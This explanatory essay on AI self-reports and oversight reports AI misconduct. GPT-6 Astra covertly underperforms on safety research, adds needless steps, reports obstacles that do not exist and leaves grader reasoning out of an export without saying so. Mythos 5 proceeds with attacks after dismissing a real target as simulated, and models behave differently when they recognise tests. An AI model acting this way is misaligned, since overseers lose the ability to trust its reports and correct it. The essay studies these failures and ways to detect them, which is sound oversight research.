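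AISI describes the model's reasoning as motivated, meaning biased towards conclusions that let it continue its task. The Indian Express reports that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking that a target was simulated but never for thinking that one was real. If these were ordinary mistakes, some should have gone the other way. A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that most of what a model meets in a test is simulated, so a model that expects simulations will err mostly in that direction. But if the model had been willing to attack only because it sincerely believed the target was simulated, a statement that the maintainer was real should have prevented at least some attacks, unless the model dismissed it as part of the test.

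### A model that did less without saying so

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had been underperforming on some safety research without telling the researchers. Staff had noticed it adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in most sessions where this happened, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. The company's monitoring programs did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

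*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, describes the experiment that followed. OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation. One task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Graders used a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16 per cent when it looked like capabilities research, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

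OpenAI then removed more and more runs from the comparison to see what explained the gap:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose reasoning states an intention to hold back help secretly | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose reasoning contains even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Stated intentions to hold back account for only 0.3 points of the gap. Removing the runs with ethical doubts closes most of the rest, so the written reasoning often contained a warning sign but seldom the decision to hold back. The doubts may not have caused the poor work, since they might be more common on the tasks where, for some other reason, the safety framing had the strongest effect.

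A few cases clearly involve honesty. A researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary, withholding relevant information it had about its own work. Such explicit decisions were rare in OpenAI's internal use, appearing in 0.25 per cent of safety-related tasks and 0.11 per cent of ordinary capabilities tasks.

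Most of the gap is harder to classify. The model may have represented that it was holding back but not written this down. Or a doubt may have reduced its effort without the model representing the reduction. The evidence fits both explanations, but they call for different remedies, because rewarding honesty can't help a model report something it doesn't represent.

OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. An instruction to be careful increased the gap by half. The company found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or deliberately obstructing safety research, though it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In certain tests, one of the automatic graders used in that stage scored covert underperformance higher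 than open refusal or complete work. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the problem, but such scoring could teach a model to give reports that do not match its conduct.

An open refusal is much easier for an overseer to deal with than a hidden one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four earlier models. Two of them often refused such work, but because they refused openly, the researchers could rephrase the task or give it to another model. By contrast, one OpenAI researcher's project with Astra made no progress for days, until switching to a different model solved the problem.

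The failure persists in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported their work.

All of these cases concern language models. The premise is much more likely to hold for a BDI agent whose explanations come from a trace of its decisions. For a language model, overseers need to test the link between report and action for each kind of behaviour. The replays and the matched tasks are two ways to do this without trusting the report.

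### Training models to confess

OpenAI has also tried to make self-reports more honest. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 write a second text after its normal answer. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether its answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and its score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test of its code loses no reward by admitting it.

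In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. The percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it broke them in 20 per cent of cases, it concealed or overlooked 22 per cent of its violations, compared with about 9 per cent if it broke them in half of cases.

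Confession training changes a model's incentives, so it should help most when the model has information about a failure but leaves it out, as Astra did with the exported data. It helps less when the model doesn't recognise the failure. If Mythos 5 had concluded that the maintainer was simulated, it could have sincerely reported that it had followed every rule. The grader also has to recognise an honest confession. If it can't check the facts, training may reward confessions that only sound honest.

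### What people do with a robot's self-assessment

Conlon and colleagues tested whether reports help the people who receive them. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long and 8 wide. The map showed only the squares near the robot and those it had already explored. Obstacles blocked the way, debris pushed the robot off course when it was driving itself, and a crater ended the task in failure. Participants could take the controls, hand them back or abort the mission at any moment.

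For each map, the robot ran 100 simulations and computed a version of the outcome score that Israelsen and colleagues designed. It then rated its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received these reports, while others received reports that the program picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks with no report. Some robots followed their planned policy, and the rest followed it only half the time and otherwise moved at random.

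Participants earned a bonus for good judgement. They started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. If the robot has a probability p of getting through by itself, letting it drive is worth 5p points on average, and aborting is worth 2. Aborting is therefore better than letting the robot drive when p is below 40 per cent, so a participant with no idea of p had little basis for choosing between the two.

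Participants who received informed reports failed less often than those without reports, with a moderate effect size. They also aborted more often, so the drop in failures overstates how many more robots reached the goal. Given the bonus rule, some of those aborts were probably good decisions.

The researchers also measured who did the driving, using

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) ÷ (all moves).

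If the robot makes 15 moves and the person makes 5, the result is 0.5. People left much more of the driving to the robot when it reported fair or better confidence than when it reported bad or very bad confidence. Reported trust rose only slightly with informed reports, an increase that chance could explain, but it rose a great deal when the robot drove well. Reports can therefore change how people use a robot without changing how much they say they trust it.

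This shift in control is useful only if the robot's reports are accurate, but participants tended to follow them either way. When a report of "very good" had been chosen at random, the participant was still likely to let the robot drive. Such over-reliance makes the overconfidence of software agents more dangerous, because an operator who followed their estimates as readily would accept a great deal of faulty work.

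The study also leaves some doubt about why failures fell. The main test compared informed reports with no reports and left out the random ones. Any message about confidence might make people more careful, and only a comparison with random reports could separate that effect from the value of the information. Each person did several tasks, but the statistical test treated the tasks as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulations, as the paper describes them, also assumed that the robot would follow its policy. If so, even the informed reports were too optimistic about the robots that moved at random half the time.

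A designer could reduce over-reliance by showing each report next to the robot's record, such as 6 successes in the last 10 attempts for which it reported "good" confidence. This would give people a reason to discount reports from a robot whose earlier reports had been unreliable. It would not help on a long mission if conditions changed after the report. Conlon and colleagues warn that an assessment made before a mission can quickly become outdated and lead a person to push the robot beyond its limits. They planned to work on assessments that the robot updates during the mission.

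### Self-knowledge and the recognition of tests

A language model that represents its own situation can recognise when people are testing it. It may have learned from its training text how developers evaluate models. If it also represents that it is one of these models, that its tools look artificial and that someone will grade the result, it can infer that the task is probably a test. It may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use, whether or not it plans to deceive.

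A model can badly distort test results even if it recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of real tasks, recognises 80 per cent of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The testers will see violations in only 2 per cent of their runs.

Current models recognise many tests. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessor did, even though it wrote down less of its reasoning, so the true rate may be higher. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tested the model before release, concluded that this awareness seriously limited what its tests could show. OpenAI found even more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. In the AISI case, newer Claude models behaved better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)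 reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Recognising a test can make a model look less safe. Mythos 5 treated the possibility that its surroundings were simulated as a reason to go ahead with bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, any model could excuse its conduct by claiming that nothing was real, and it might make the same claim when its surroundings were real.

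Minimising agents' self-knowledge would be a mistake. A rover's slip estimate or a truck's delivery score would not help the machine recognise a test. The risk comes from an agent's knowledge of its wider situation, and language models learn much of that from ordinary training, whether or not anyone builds them a self-model for oversight. Agents also need some of this knowledge to behave well. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude would have been safer if it had recognised that its internet connection was real.

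Developers could try to improve a model's estimates of its competence without improving its ability to recognise tests, but it is uncertain how far the two can be separated. Meanwhile, evaluators can make tests more realistic and check behaviour in actual use rather than relying on good conduct in tests. A second risk of self-models is that an agent's high estimate of its own abilities will expand its authority. Gated exploration limits this risk by having a person decide whether to grant permission.

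### What European law asks overseers to understand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human understanding of a system's limits a legal requirement. It covers high-risk systems, a category that includes many programs used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

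- properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

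The Act doesn't require a system to have a self-model. A provider can explain capacities and limitations in the written instructions that Article 13 requires, and that may be enough for a program whose performance rarely changes. But an overseer can't learn from instructions written before delivery that a sensor failed this morning, so a self-assessment could help with the duty to monitor. It could also encourage the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about. Conlon's participants relied on random reports about as much as real ones, so a provider that adds a confidence display would need to test whether overseers can tell when to ignore it.
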